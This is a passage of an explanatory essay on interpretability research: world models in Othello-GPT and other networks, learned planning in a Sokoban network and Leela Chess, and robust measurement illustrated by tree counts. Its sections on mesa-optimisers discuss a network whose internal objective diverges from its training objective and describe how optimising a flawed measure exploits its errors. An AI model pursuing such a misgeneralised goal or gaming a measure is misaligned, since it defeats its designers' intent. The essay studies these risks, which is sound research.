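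The neurons and the subtotal can't go in one causal diagram, as the mouse and its cheese can, because the neurons completely determine the subtotal, so nobody can change it while holding them fixed. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show that when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no causal graph that correctly represents all the independences between them. Causal abstraction avoids this problem by keeping the two levels in separate models. Garrabrant and colleagues instead propose a new kind of model that can contain both, but they haven't yet applied it to neural networks.

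### When the map does the work

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map may be, which makes the test almost worthless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that take their new values from other inputs.

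The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some pattern of activations in each layer would produce each possible output. The map can then recover the original input from the activations and calculate from it whatever intermediate quantity the proposed algorithm needs. When a researcher changes that quantity, the map produces activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The proposed algorithm therefore passes the test perfectly, even though the map is doing the algorithm's computation.

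Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and found that the maps could succeed even with networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a language model is given text in which two people find something and one of them gives it to somebody, and the model must name the other person. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a sufficiently complex map, this algorithm matched untrained language models 100% of the time.

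They also found that the choice of map affects where in a network a variable seems to be. In a network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the relevant information had become harder to reach. The difference between the layers disappeared with nonlinear maps.

In practice, most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent concepts linearly. They can also test a map on inputs it hasn't seen. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complex map did badly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Researchers can also try the same method on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with their probes. Their nonlinear probe could combine two facts about a disc but was not powerful enough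 to replay a whole game from the moves.

These precautions are sensible, but none comes with a general argument for where to draw the line. As a language model learned the naming task, the success of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. They recommend deciding case by case.

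### Good predictions from a bad map

Othello-GPT may also give too optimistic a picture of what networks learn. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. They counted a model's map as coherent if the model treated different routes to the same junction alike and distinguished different junctions. Almost every turn their models proposed was legal, but the models often failed both tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions and found streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible.

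This had practical consequences. A model trained on shortest routes reached its destination on nearly all trips, but on only about two-thirds when random detours replaced about 1% of its chosen turns. A model trained on random wandering handled detours far better, perhaps because its training included places that no sensible route would pass through. Othello-GPT likewise made illegal moves much less often when trained on random games than on expert ones.

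In a second experiment, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning anything it could reuse as a law of gravitation.

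They also found that networks that had learned Othello, when adapted to new tasks, tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the earlier probes, which show that the network records the board. But what the network learns next may depend more on which moves are legal than on where the discs are.

### An argument that capable agents must have a world model

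Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue in the other direction, with a theorem. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

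$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. For example, the mouse on the icy floor steps the way it intends 75% of the time. Suppose it can press one lever to bet that at most 14 of its next 20 steps will go as intended, or another to bet that more than 14 will. A mouse that chooses well takes the second bet, which wins 62% of the time. If the threshold is 15 instead of 14, it should switch to the first bet, which wins 59% of the time. The switch at 15 out of 20 reveals the 75%.

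For this floor, an agent that always does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.065 of the true probability, or within 0.20 if the goals have up to 11 steps. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, even the 101-step agent's estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.005, which is five times the probability itself, so such an agent needn't know much about rare events.

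Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes both assumptions and requires the agent to succeed on a smaller set of goals. Agents that randomise still reveal their environment, but the estimates of it are less accurate.

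The theorem is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' results, because their navigation model fails after a few detours and so doesn't meet the theorem's standard of competence. The theorem also implies that such failures will occur, since an agent whose choices don't reflect how its environment works must do badly on some goals. Real systems will usually be more competent than the navigation model but fall short of the theorem's standard. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

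But the theorem concerns what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and doesn't require any particular structure inside the agent. An agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table would count as containing a world model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. The person offering the bets must also describe the goals in terms of states, so needs to know the right variables in advance.

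### What people mean by "world model"

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now apply it to systems as different as video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the effects of actions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that an internal state can be good enough to predict observations but omit distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

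In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) give a strict definition of a faithful world model. They study systems in which one network compresses observations into an internal state and another predicts how that state will change after each action. They call such a model faithful if different states of the environment have different internal states, and if predicting the next internal state gives the same answer as letting the environment change and then encoding the result. The second condition has the same form as the test for causal abstraction, with the agent's actions in place of the researcher's interventions.

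They tested three leading systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. None was faithful. When the systems learned from images, their predictions for the pole went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes could read positions from the internal states fairly accurately, but velocities less accurately. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still get high rewards, perhaps because they had found shortcuts for a single task or other parts of the system contained the missing information.

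Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a system a perfect record of the current state and added errors only to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the predictions and rewards got worse. An accurate probe of the current state is therefore poor evidence that a system accurately models how its world changes.

| Work | What counts as a world model | Finding |
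|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | A record of the current state that affects the output | Othello-GPT has one |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2024 | Treating routes to the same place alike and telling different places apart | Navigation models often fail |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2025 | A tendency to apply the true laws when learning a new task | A network that predicts orbits lacks it |
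| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that someone can work out from the agent's choices | Sufficiently general agents must have one |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | An internal state that preserves the real state and changes in step with it | Three leading systems lack one |

### Which maps should count

Most of these definitions need a map between the inside of a system and the world outside, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the map must be restricted. A theory of abstraction could supply a principled restriction by identifying the natural variables in the environment and the form in which a trained network should represent them. Researchers could then reject a map because it violated the theory, rather than because it seemed too complicated.

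Natural latents don't yet provide this restriction, because they concern only how much information one thing contains about another. The list of moves contains all the information needed to work out the Othello board, and so does an untrained network that preserves its whole input. By that standard, both are as good as a network that has already worked out the board. To distinguish that network from the other two, the theory would also have to account for how much calculation the map still has to do.

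Researchers didn't need the theory to study Othello-GPT. Linear probes, interventions and comparisons with untrained networks give good evidence that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it. But the researchers knew the rules of the game and could try a second set of labels when the first did badly. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes for black and white, they would have found little difference between the trained and untrained networks, and might well have concluded that the network had no model of the board. Anyone trying to show that a network *doesn't* contain something risks the same mistake, usually without known rules to suggest which labels to try next.

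## Whether a network that solves Sokoban contains an optimiser

Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, so a record of the board is nearly all it needs. A network that has to reach a goal may also need to compare ways of getting there. Researchers have looked for this kind of comparison in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The network they have studied most seems to run a kind of search, although nobody programmed one into it.

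### Why a learned search would matter

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

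Training algorithms are optimisers in this sense, since they search for weights that score well. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Its designers chose the training objective but not the objective that the network's own search uses. Training favours any search objective that leads to good scores on the training examples.

Suppose a network learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, a network that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to the chair. Its abilities still work, but its objective is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues consider this more dangerous than ordinary incompetence. They assume a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective,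 but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### A ball, a thermostat and a lookup table

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by behaviour instead. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so a building site and its builders form one system, and the builders will replace a wall if someone removes it at night.

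Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. The table adds three other systems on which the two definitions can be compared.

| System | Optimiser by Flint's definition? | Optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | Yes. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it. | No. Nothing compares alternatives. |
| A thermostat and its room | Yes. The room returns to the chosen temperature after someone opens a window. | No. It compares one reading with one setting. |
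| A Sokoban game with a table that lists the right move for every position | Yes. It reaches a solution even if someone moves a box, as long as the puzzle is still solvable. | No. It looks up each move. |
| A Sokoban program that works out a whole solution and then plays it without looking | Barely. One displaced box can ruin the solution. | Yes. It searches for a plan that solves the puzzle. |

Flint's definition allows for degrees. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. They are also easier to retarget, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different target, whereas no tiny change will make the ball alone roll somewhere else. A thermostat is easy to retarget too, because it has a dial.

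Flint's definition may be more useful for judging whether a system is dangerous now, because a powerful system that reliably produces a bad outcome is dangerous whether or not it searches. The internal definition matters more for predicting what a system will do in untested situations, because a search may find a solution in a position where a lookup table, having no entry for it, would be useless.

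### Reading a plan from the network

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target and cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard puzzles in this research have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

The network uses the DRC design, which Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so the network's memory resembles a stack of 96 grids, each laid out like the board. The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for solving puzzles. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

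Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the same square of the actual board.

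The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually joins the boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched routes on these maps grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the network used these maps, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

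| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the player walk the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the player push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random control vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the network is therefore sometimes enough to make it take the longer route. The probes' vectors still succeeded much more often in every layer.

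Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Waiting would not help a system that simply looked up its moves. With the extra time, the maps predicted the network's later actions more accurately. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from the extra time only once the probes could read its plans well. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found that showing a DRC network the first position ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

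### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues partly explained the weights of another DRC network. They inspected all 96 of its grids and found that 59 store the plan. For example, a high number on a square in one of the "right" grids means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 grids had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of grids, they also tested random sets of 37 plan grids, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

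Reading these grids doesn't require a probe, and editing them works better than editing through probes. In a test on 10,000 moves, editing the grids for the player's movements produced the intended move 53% of the time, compared with 21% for a probe. The researchers think probes also pick up numbers that merely correlate with the plan.

The network builds the plan in roughly this way:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player mark the first few squares of possible routes.
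2. Other filters extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to go straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that has hit a dead end and erase its last few squares, so that an alternative can grow.
4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher number wins.

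The third step resembles the backtracking of an ordinary search program. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at a dead end positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring square in 85% of cases for long-term plans. The figure was only 49% for short-term plans, where negative numbers also have other uses.

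The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair it. The network had trained on boards ten squares wide, including the outer walls, and it failed on zigzag puzzles more than 15 squares wide because its plans faded with distance. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

They found the same main structures in four more networks with the same design that were trained separately. Their explanation is incomplete. It leaves 21 of the 96 grids unlabelled and doesn't account for how the network switches between boxes, or why shifting the player by one square sometimes changes the plan unnecessarily.

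### What the network is optimising

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network settles whether mesa-optimisers exist, and that its objective differs slightly from the training objective. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, so the network should prefer short routes. But the numbers in its plan don't record route length. The network usually takes a short route because short routes join up first.

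They demonstrated this on a level with two routes to the target, 13 and 7 squares long. They put both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, the network chose the short one.

One explanation is that the network's objective is to find any route that works. Another is that its objective includes length, which it roughly estimates from how quickly routes join up. That estimate fails when someone fills in most of a route beforehand. As with *E. coli*, behaviour alone doesn't distinguish an odd goal from an imperfect way of pursuing a normal one. Looking at the weights helps, because Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate record of length that the network was failing to use.

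It is also unclear whether the network represents its objective "explicitly", as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The same numbers encode both which way a box will go and how promising that direction is. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, which estimates how good each action is, but acknowledge several differences. The network has much more in common with a search program than a bottle cap does, but whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly".

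### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier result comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and outputs a move, yet it still plays very well. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

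Leela stores separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. They were most interested in the square the player would move to on their second move, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of the middle layers typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the squares not expected to matter, the most sensitive one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A small probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

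This shows that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that it compares several lines of play, as a search would have to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that Leela compares lines of play, and finds that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead also may not determine the move Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

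Language models are harder to study because they have no board on which to look for a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues cite evidence that such models anticipate later words when writing poetry, but note that the most extensive explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt studied. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. Models that write out their reasoning are harder still to study, because a search could happen partly in the text, with each pass through the network doing only a small part of the search.

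### A plan, a search and a replaceable goal

When people say that a network contains an optimiser, they may mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

- **The network represents a plan.** The Sokoban experiments support this strongly, because researchers can read the plan, change it and predict what the network will do. The chess experiments support it for the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected.
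- **A search produces the plan.** The Sokoban evidence is good. The network extends several routes, abandons those that fail and chooses between the rest, and the researchers can point to the weights responsible. The chess evidence is weaker, since nobody has shown in similar detail how Leela generates and compares lines of play.
- **The search is a separate module with a replaceable goal.** None of these experiments shows this.

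The last of these is what Wentworth means by search in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). A search process takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. It interacts with the rest of the system only through that goal and plan. If a network had such a module, one could hope to make the network safe by giving the module a better goal.

The Sokoban network's goal can be changed only in a narrow sense. If someone moves a target, the network plans a route to the new place. But the aim of pushing boxes onto targets is built into many filters, and there is no known place where it could be replaced with another aim, such as keeping the boxes away from the walls. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the route but not the goal. The filters that extend the plan also encode how boxes move, so the network's search and world model aren't neatly separated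 either.

### Showing that there is no optimiser

Showing that a network contains no search is harder than showing that it contains one, because searches can take very different forms. A conventional chess program explores a branching tree of positions, while the Sokoban network stores overlapping routes as numbers on a grid. Someone looking only for a tree could easily conclude that the network doesn't search.

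A theorem might reduce the number of forms to check. Wentworth wants a proof that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. This is the *agent-like structure problem*. If the theorem were true and inspectors could reliably recognise both structures, failing to find them would be strong evidence that a network couldn't steer the world this way.

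Proofs about behaviour alone get "no credit", so Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models wouldn't qualify. In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a solution. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Alex Altair, 2024) describes a later project that was too short for its participants to find and prove a theorem.

A large lookup table that listed the best move for every situation would behave exactly like a planner without containing a search. Filling in the table may require a search, but an inspector examining the finished table would not find that search in it.

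A better objection is that a lookup table would be too large. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) explains that even the most efficiently encoded table grows with its number of entries, so it eventually becomes longer than a program that calculates the answers. The walls, four boxes, four targets and player can be arranged on the Sokoban board in more than $10^{29}$ ways. Many of these arrangements are unsolvable, but the network has only about a million weights, so it can't store a separate answer for each of the rest.

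This rules out a complete table, but not a large collection of rules of thumb that each cover many positions, which might fit in a network and pass most tests. It also doesn't rule out an agent whose parts are too tangled to recognise. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Flint describes a program that starts with any plan and generates many possible worlds. It adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each world, giving more weight to worlds that fit its observations, and repeats. It should eventually arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like, but it never stores a model of its overall beliefs. The program also needs more computation than that agent, so a theorem might still apply to systems that have to be efficient.

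Wentworth would accept a proof of his conjecture in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof would have to work in all such frameworks. He says that if he saw a counterexample, he might well conclude that the problem's description had left something out. This higher standard for disproof is reasonable for a conjecture that nobody has stated precisely, but it means that counterexamples like Flint's can't yet count for much against it.

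Researchers found the Sokoban network's plan without a theory of abstraction, helped by a design that keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. A theory might supply suitable variables for networks without such a layout. It might also help researchers find the boundary of a search module, since Wentworth describes it as a Markov blanket. But they would also need something like his theorem, because knowing a network's natural parts isn't enough to determine which arrangements of them amount to a search. Even with both, inspectors who looked only for a separate module with a replaceable goal might conclude that the Sokoban network contains no optimiser.

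## How trees are counted, and what robust measurement requires

Wentworth's third question is how people can measure high-level things such as trees in ways that keep working in new settings. Ecologists already count trees across whole countries and even the whole planet. Their methods work well enough for many purposes, but the totals depend on how they define a tree and how they look for one.

### Counting trunks

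In 2015, the accepted estimate of the number of trees in the world rose from about 400 billion to about 3 trillion. The earlier estimate came from satellite images, scaled up by the area of the world's forests. It began to look doubtful when a survey based on 1,170 ground measurements put the number in the Amazon basin alone at 390 billion. Crowther, Glick and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping tree density at a global scale*, then combined 429,775 ground measurements from more than 50 countries. For each of 14 types of region, such as tundra or tropical grassland, they modeled how tree density varies with climate, terrain, vegetation and land use, and used this to predict the density of forests nobody had surveyed. They estimated a total of 3.04 trillion trees, or 422 per person instead of 61.

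Crowther and colleagues counted a plant as a tree if it had a woody stem more than 10 cm thick at breast height. Nothing special happens to a plant at 10 cm. The United States inventory normally starts at 12.7 cm, and they used 10 cm because it was the only size that all the large inventories reported. Their choice of regions also affected the result. With 813 small regions instead of 14 large ones, the total was 3.25 trillion. They didn't consider the difference statistically significant, but it is more than twice the margin of error they give for the main estimate.

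Ancestry doesn't define trees any better, because trees don't form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to an oak, and a palm is more closely related to grass than to either tree. Shared DNA might help identify the copies of a bacterium, but it would pick out oaks or palms, not trees in general. Plants have evolved tall, long-lived stems many times, so "tree" may plausibly be a natural category of shape and way of life, as a defender of natural abstractions could argue. But that doesn't justify starting the count at 10 cm.

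### Counting crowns

Trunks aren't visible in satellite images, so counting trees from above requires a different definition. In *An unexpectedly large count of trees in the West African Sahara*, Brandt, Tucker and colleagues (2020) counted crowns, the leafy tops of trees, across 1.3 million square kilometres of desert and savannah. A plant counted as a tree if it had a visible shadow and a crown larger than 3 square metres. They outlined 89,899 crowns by hand on satellite images and trained a neural network to find more, and it found 1.84 billion.

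The count is very sensitive to the second condition. Half the crowns were smaller than 12 square metres, and the researchers' own size classes label everything from 3 to 15 square metres a shrub. They also estimated how many plants they had missed just below the limit, which makes it possible to work out roughly what other limits would have given:

| Smallest crown counted | Number of trees |
|---|---|
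| 1 m² | 2.2–2.3 billion (partly extrapolated) |
| 3 m² | 1.84 billion |
| 12 m² | About 0.9 billion |
| 15 m², which excludes "shrubs" | Less than 0.9 billion |

Their main discovery, tree cover in an area where earlier maps had mostly shown none, is more robust than their total count. The earlier maps missed this cover because they were designed to find forests. Larger crowns provide most of it, so the discovery would hold even if shrubs were left out.

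Counting crowns can include plants that counting trunks would exclude, and it can miss trees that counting trunks would include. A wide bush may have no stem thicker than 10 cm, and a tree with a thick trunk may be hidden beneath its neighbours.

### Newer counts

Different methods sometimes lead to similar totals. In *Building a 'green ledger' for China's 142.6 billion trees*, Guo (2025) describes his team's decade-long count. The team flew laser-scanning drones over 1,400 square kilometres, counted the trees there with software, and extrapolated to the rest of the country (Live Science, *Chinese scientists use laser drones to count the country's trees*, 2025). Crowther and colleagues' figure for China, as reported by PBS, was 139 billion, within 3% of Guo's 142.6 billion. This is encouraging, though two totals can also agree because their errors happen to cancel out.

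Estimates agree less well elsewhere. *How many trees are there in the North American boreal forest?* (2025) puts the number at 277 billion, 31% more than an earlier estimate of 211 billion. The new figure has a standard deviation of 138 billion, about twice the difference between the two estimates.

Researchers are also trying to find individual trees all over the world with one program. Gominski, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Trees as Gaussians*, trained a network on about 14 billion trees that software had located in laser scans taken from aircraft. The network estimates how likely each point in a satellite image is to be the centre of a tree, and a threshold determines which points count. Against trees that people had marked by hand, the network scored 0.51 out of 1, which is about what a program would score if it found half the marked trees and half its detections were correct. The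 researchers set a separate threshold for each type of region, and they think choosing one for each image would work even better. They emphasise in EIN Presswire's *Counting trees from space with artificial intelligence* (2026) that this isn't a final global census.

Trees are particularly difficult to count in dense forest, because neighbouring crowns merge into one green surface. Gominski, Mugabowindekwe and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Trees from Satellite Imagery with Noisy Supervision*, argue that the notion of an individual tree in dense forest is "inherently ill-defined" at satellite resolution. Their program gives each point in the image a density and adds up the densities to get the count, so it doesn't have to separate the trees. A tree standing alone appears as a sharp peak that adds up to about one. The densities in a patch of forest might add up to 40 without showing where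 one tree ends and the next begins. During training, the penalty is small for placing a tree slightly to one side of its label and larger for placing it far away.

The difficulty comes partly from the images, since a person walking through the same forest could count the trunks. But the example shows that a useful total doesn't always require a boundary around each object.

### What makes a measure robust

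A robust measure has to keep tracking what it is meant to measure, both in unfamiliar conditions and when somebody is trying hard to get a good score.

Brandt and colleagues found that a tree-detecting network trained in one region could perform poorly in another, so they needed labelled examples from many landscapes, seasons and types of satellite. Training this way is manageable when people can check the results against trees they can see, but it would be much harder for an unfamiliar kind of agent inside a neural network.

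The second test concerns Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. Suppose a government wants forests to store carbon and pays landowners for each tree. If it counted trunks over 10 cm thick, landowners would earn the most by packing in thin trees. If it used satellites to count crowns over 3 square metres, they could plant shrubs, since a crown two metres across is large enough to count. In Crowther and colleagues' data, tree density accounted for only 14% of the variation in the carbon that plants stored, partly because the densest forests are often young ones full of small trees.

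It is tempting to conclude that a measure must be exact before anyone can safely optimise it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that it needn't be. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of a plan $x$ and $M(x)$ its measured value, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $\hat{x}$ is the plan with the highest measured value and $x^*$ is the one that is really best, then

$$U(\hat{x}) \ge M(\hat{x}) - \epsilon \ge M(x^*) - \epsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

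The first and last steps hold because the error is at most $\epsilon$, and the middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ has the highest measured value. Optimising the measure therefore gives a true value at most $2\epsilon$ below the best possible.

The guarantee disappears if the measure fails badly anywhere. Here are three invented plans for a piece of land:

| Plan | True value | Measured value | Error |
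|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed woodland | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Orchard | 72 | 77 | 5 |
| Closely packed poles | 10 | 95 | 85 |

If the choice is between the woodland and the orchard, the measure ranks the orchard higher. Choosing it loses 8 points, which is within the limit of 10. Once someone thinks of the poles, the measure ranks them highest, and the loss rises to 70 points.

A low average error doesn't prevent this. If the poles were one plan among a thousand and the error was never above 5 on the others, the average error would be at most 5.08. Anyone who tested the measure on a random sample of plans would probably think it was fine, but a landowner who compared all thousand would choose the poles. Researchers usually assess tree detectors by their average accuracy on test images, which is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe to optimise.

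In Wentworth's argument, "everywhere" means every plan the optimiser could find and carry out. A more capable optimiser has more such plans, so a measure that is safe for a landowner to optimise may not be safe for a powerful AI. Tests can cover only some of the plans, which is a good reason to want a theory that covers the rest. Another way to satisfy the condition is to restrict the optimiser to plans for which the measure is known to work. For example, a government could pay only for woodland that follows an approved planting scheme. This rules out some good plans that nobody has approved, and it works only if the restriction itself is hard to get round.

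### A measure that survives an adversary

Wentworth gives mutual information as an example of a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure. For a device that leaks secrets by radio, a short calculation shows how much a correlation measure can miss.

Let the secret $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be $Y = X^2$. Correlation is zero whenever the covariance is zero, and here the covariance is

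$$E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y] = E[X^3] - 0 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.$$

The positive and negative values cancel, because $Y$ is just as large when $X$ is −1 as when it is 1. But an eavesdropper still learns a lot. Before seeing $Y$, they have $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits of uncertainty about $X$. If $Y$ is 0, they know that $X$ is 0. If $Y$ is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, $X$ could be −1 or 1, and they have one bit of uncertainty left. On average, $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of a bit remains, so the mutual information is

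$$I(X;Y) = \log_2 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

Correlation is a good measure of leakage under some conditions. If the two signals jointly follow a normal distribution, their mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so zero correlation means that nothing leaks. Under other conditions correlation is useless as a measure, and an adversary has every reason to look for them.

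If engineers reduce the mutual information between the secret and the signals they thought of to zero, an adversary can learn nothing about the secret from those signals. But if the device also gives off heat in a pattern that depends on the secret, an eavesdropper with a heat sensor can ignore the radio. Mutual information would still be the right measure, but the engineers would have failed to apply it to heat.

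Mutual information is a robust definition of a relation between variables that someone has already chosen. A robust definition of a tree would also have to specify which parts of the world to look at. The example shows that robust definitions exist for some intuitive concepts, but not whether "tree" or "agent" is one of them.

### An instrument for measuring abstractions

Wentworth proposes an instrument for finding out, the pragmascope, named from the Greek *pragma*, "thing". In *The Plan* he called it a thermometer of abstraction, and his 2022 essay *The Pragmascope Idea* explains what it would have to do.

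He begins by asking why thermometers are useful. When two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools down and the one with the lower reading warms up, whatever they are made of. If heat instead always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green, and from green to red, no thermometer could work, because the red object's reading would have to be higher than the blue one's, the blue one's higher than the green one's, and the green one's higher than the red one's. Thermometers work only because one number per object is enough to predict which way heat will flow.

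The pragmascope would depend on a different regularity, that many kinds of mind in the same environment end up using the same summaries of it. This is the central part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In practice, the instrument would be a computer program used in roughly this way:

1. Train a neural network on data from the environment.
2. Find the structures in the network that, according to a theorem nobody has yet proved, should match natural abstractions in the environment.
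3. Translate them into a standard form that people can read.
4. Repeat this with a network of a different design and compare the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the two lists should overlap heavily, and people should recognise many of the items on them. Each list should also match its network's abilities, so a network should make accurate predictions about trees if they are on its list and fail if they aren't. This last test is useful because it could expose an instrument that merely produced plausible lists.

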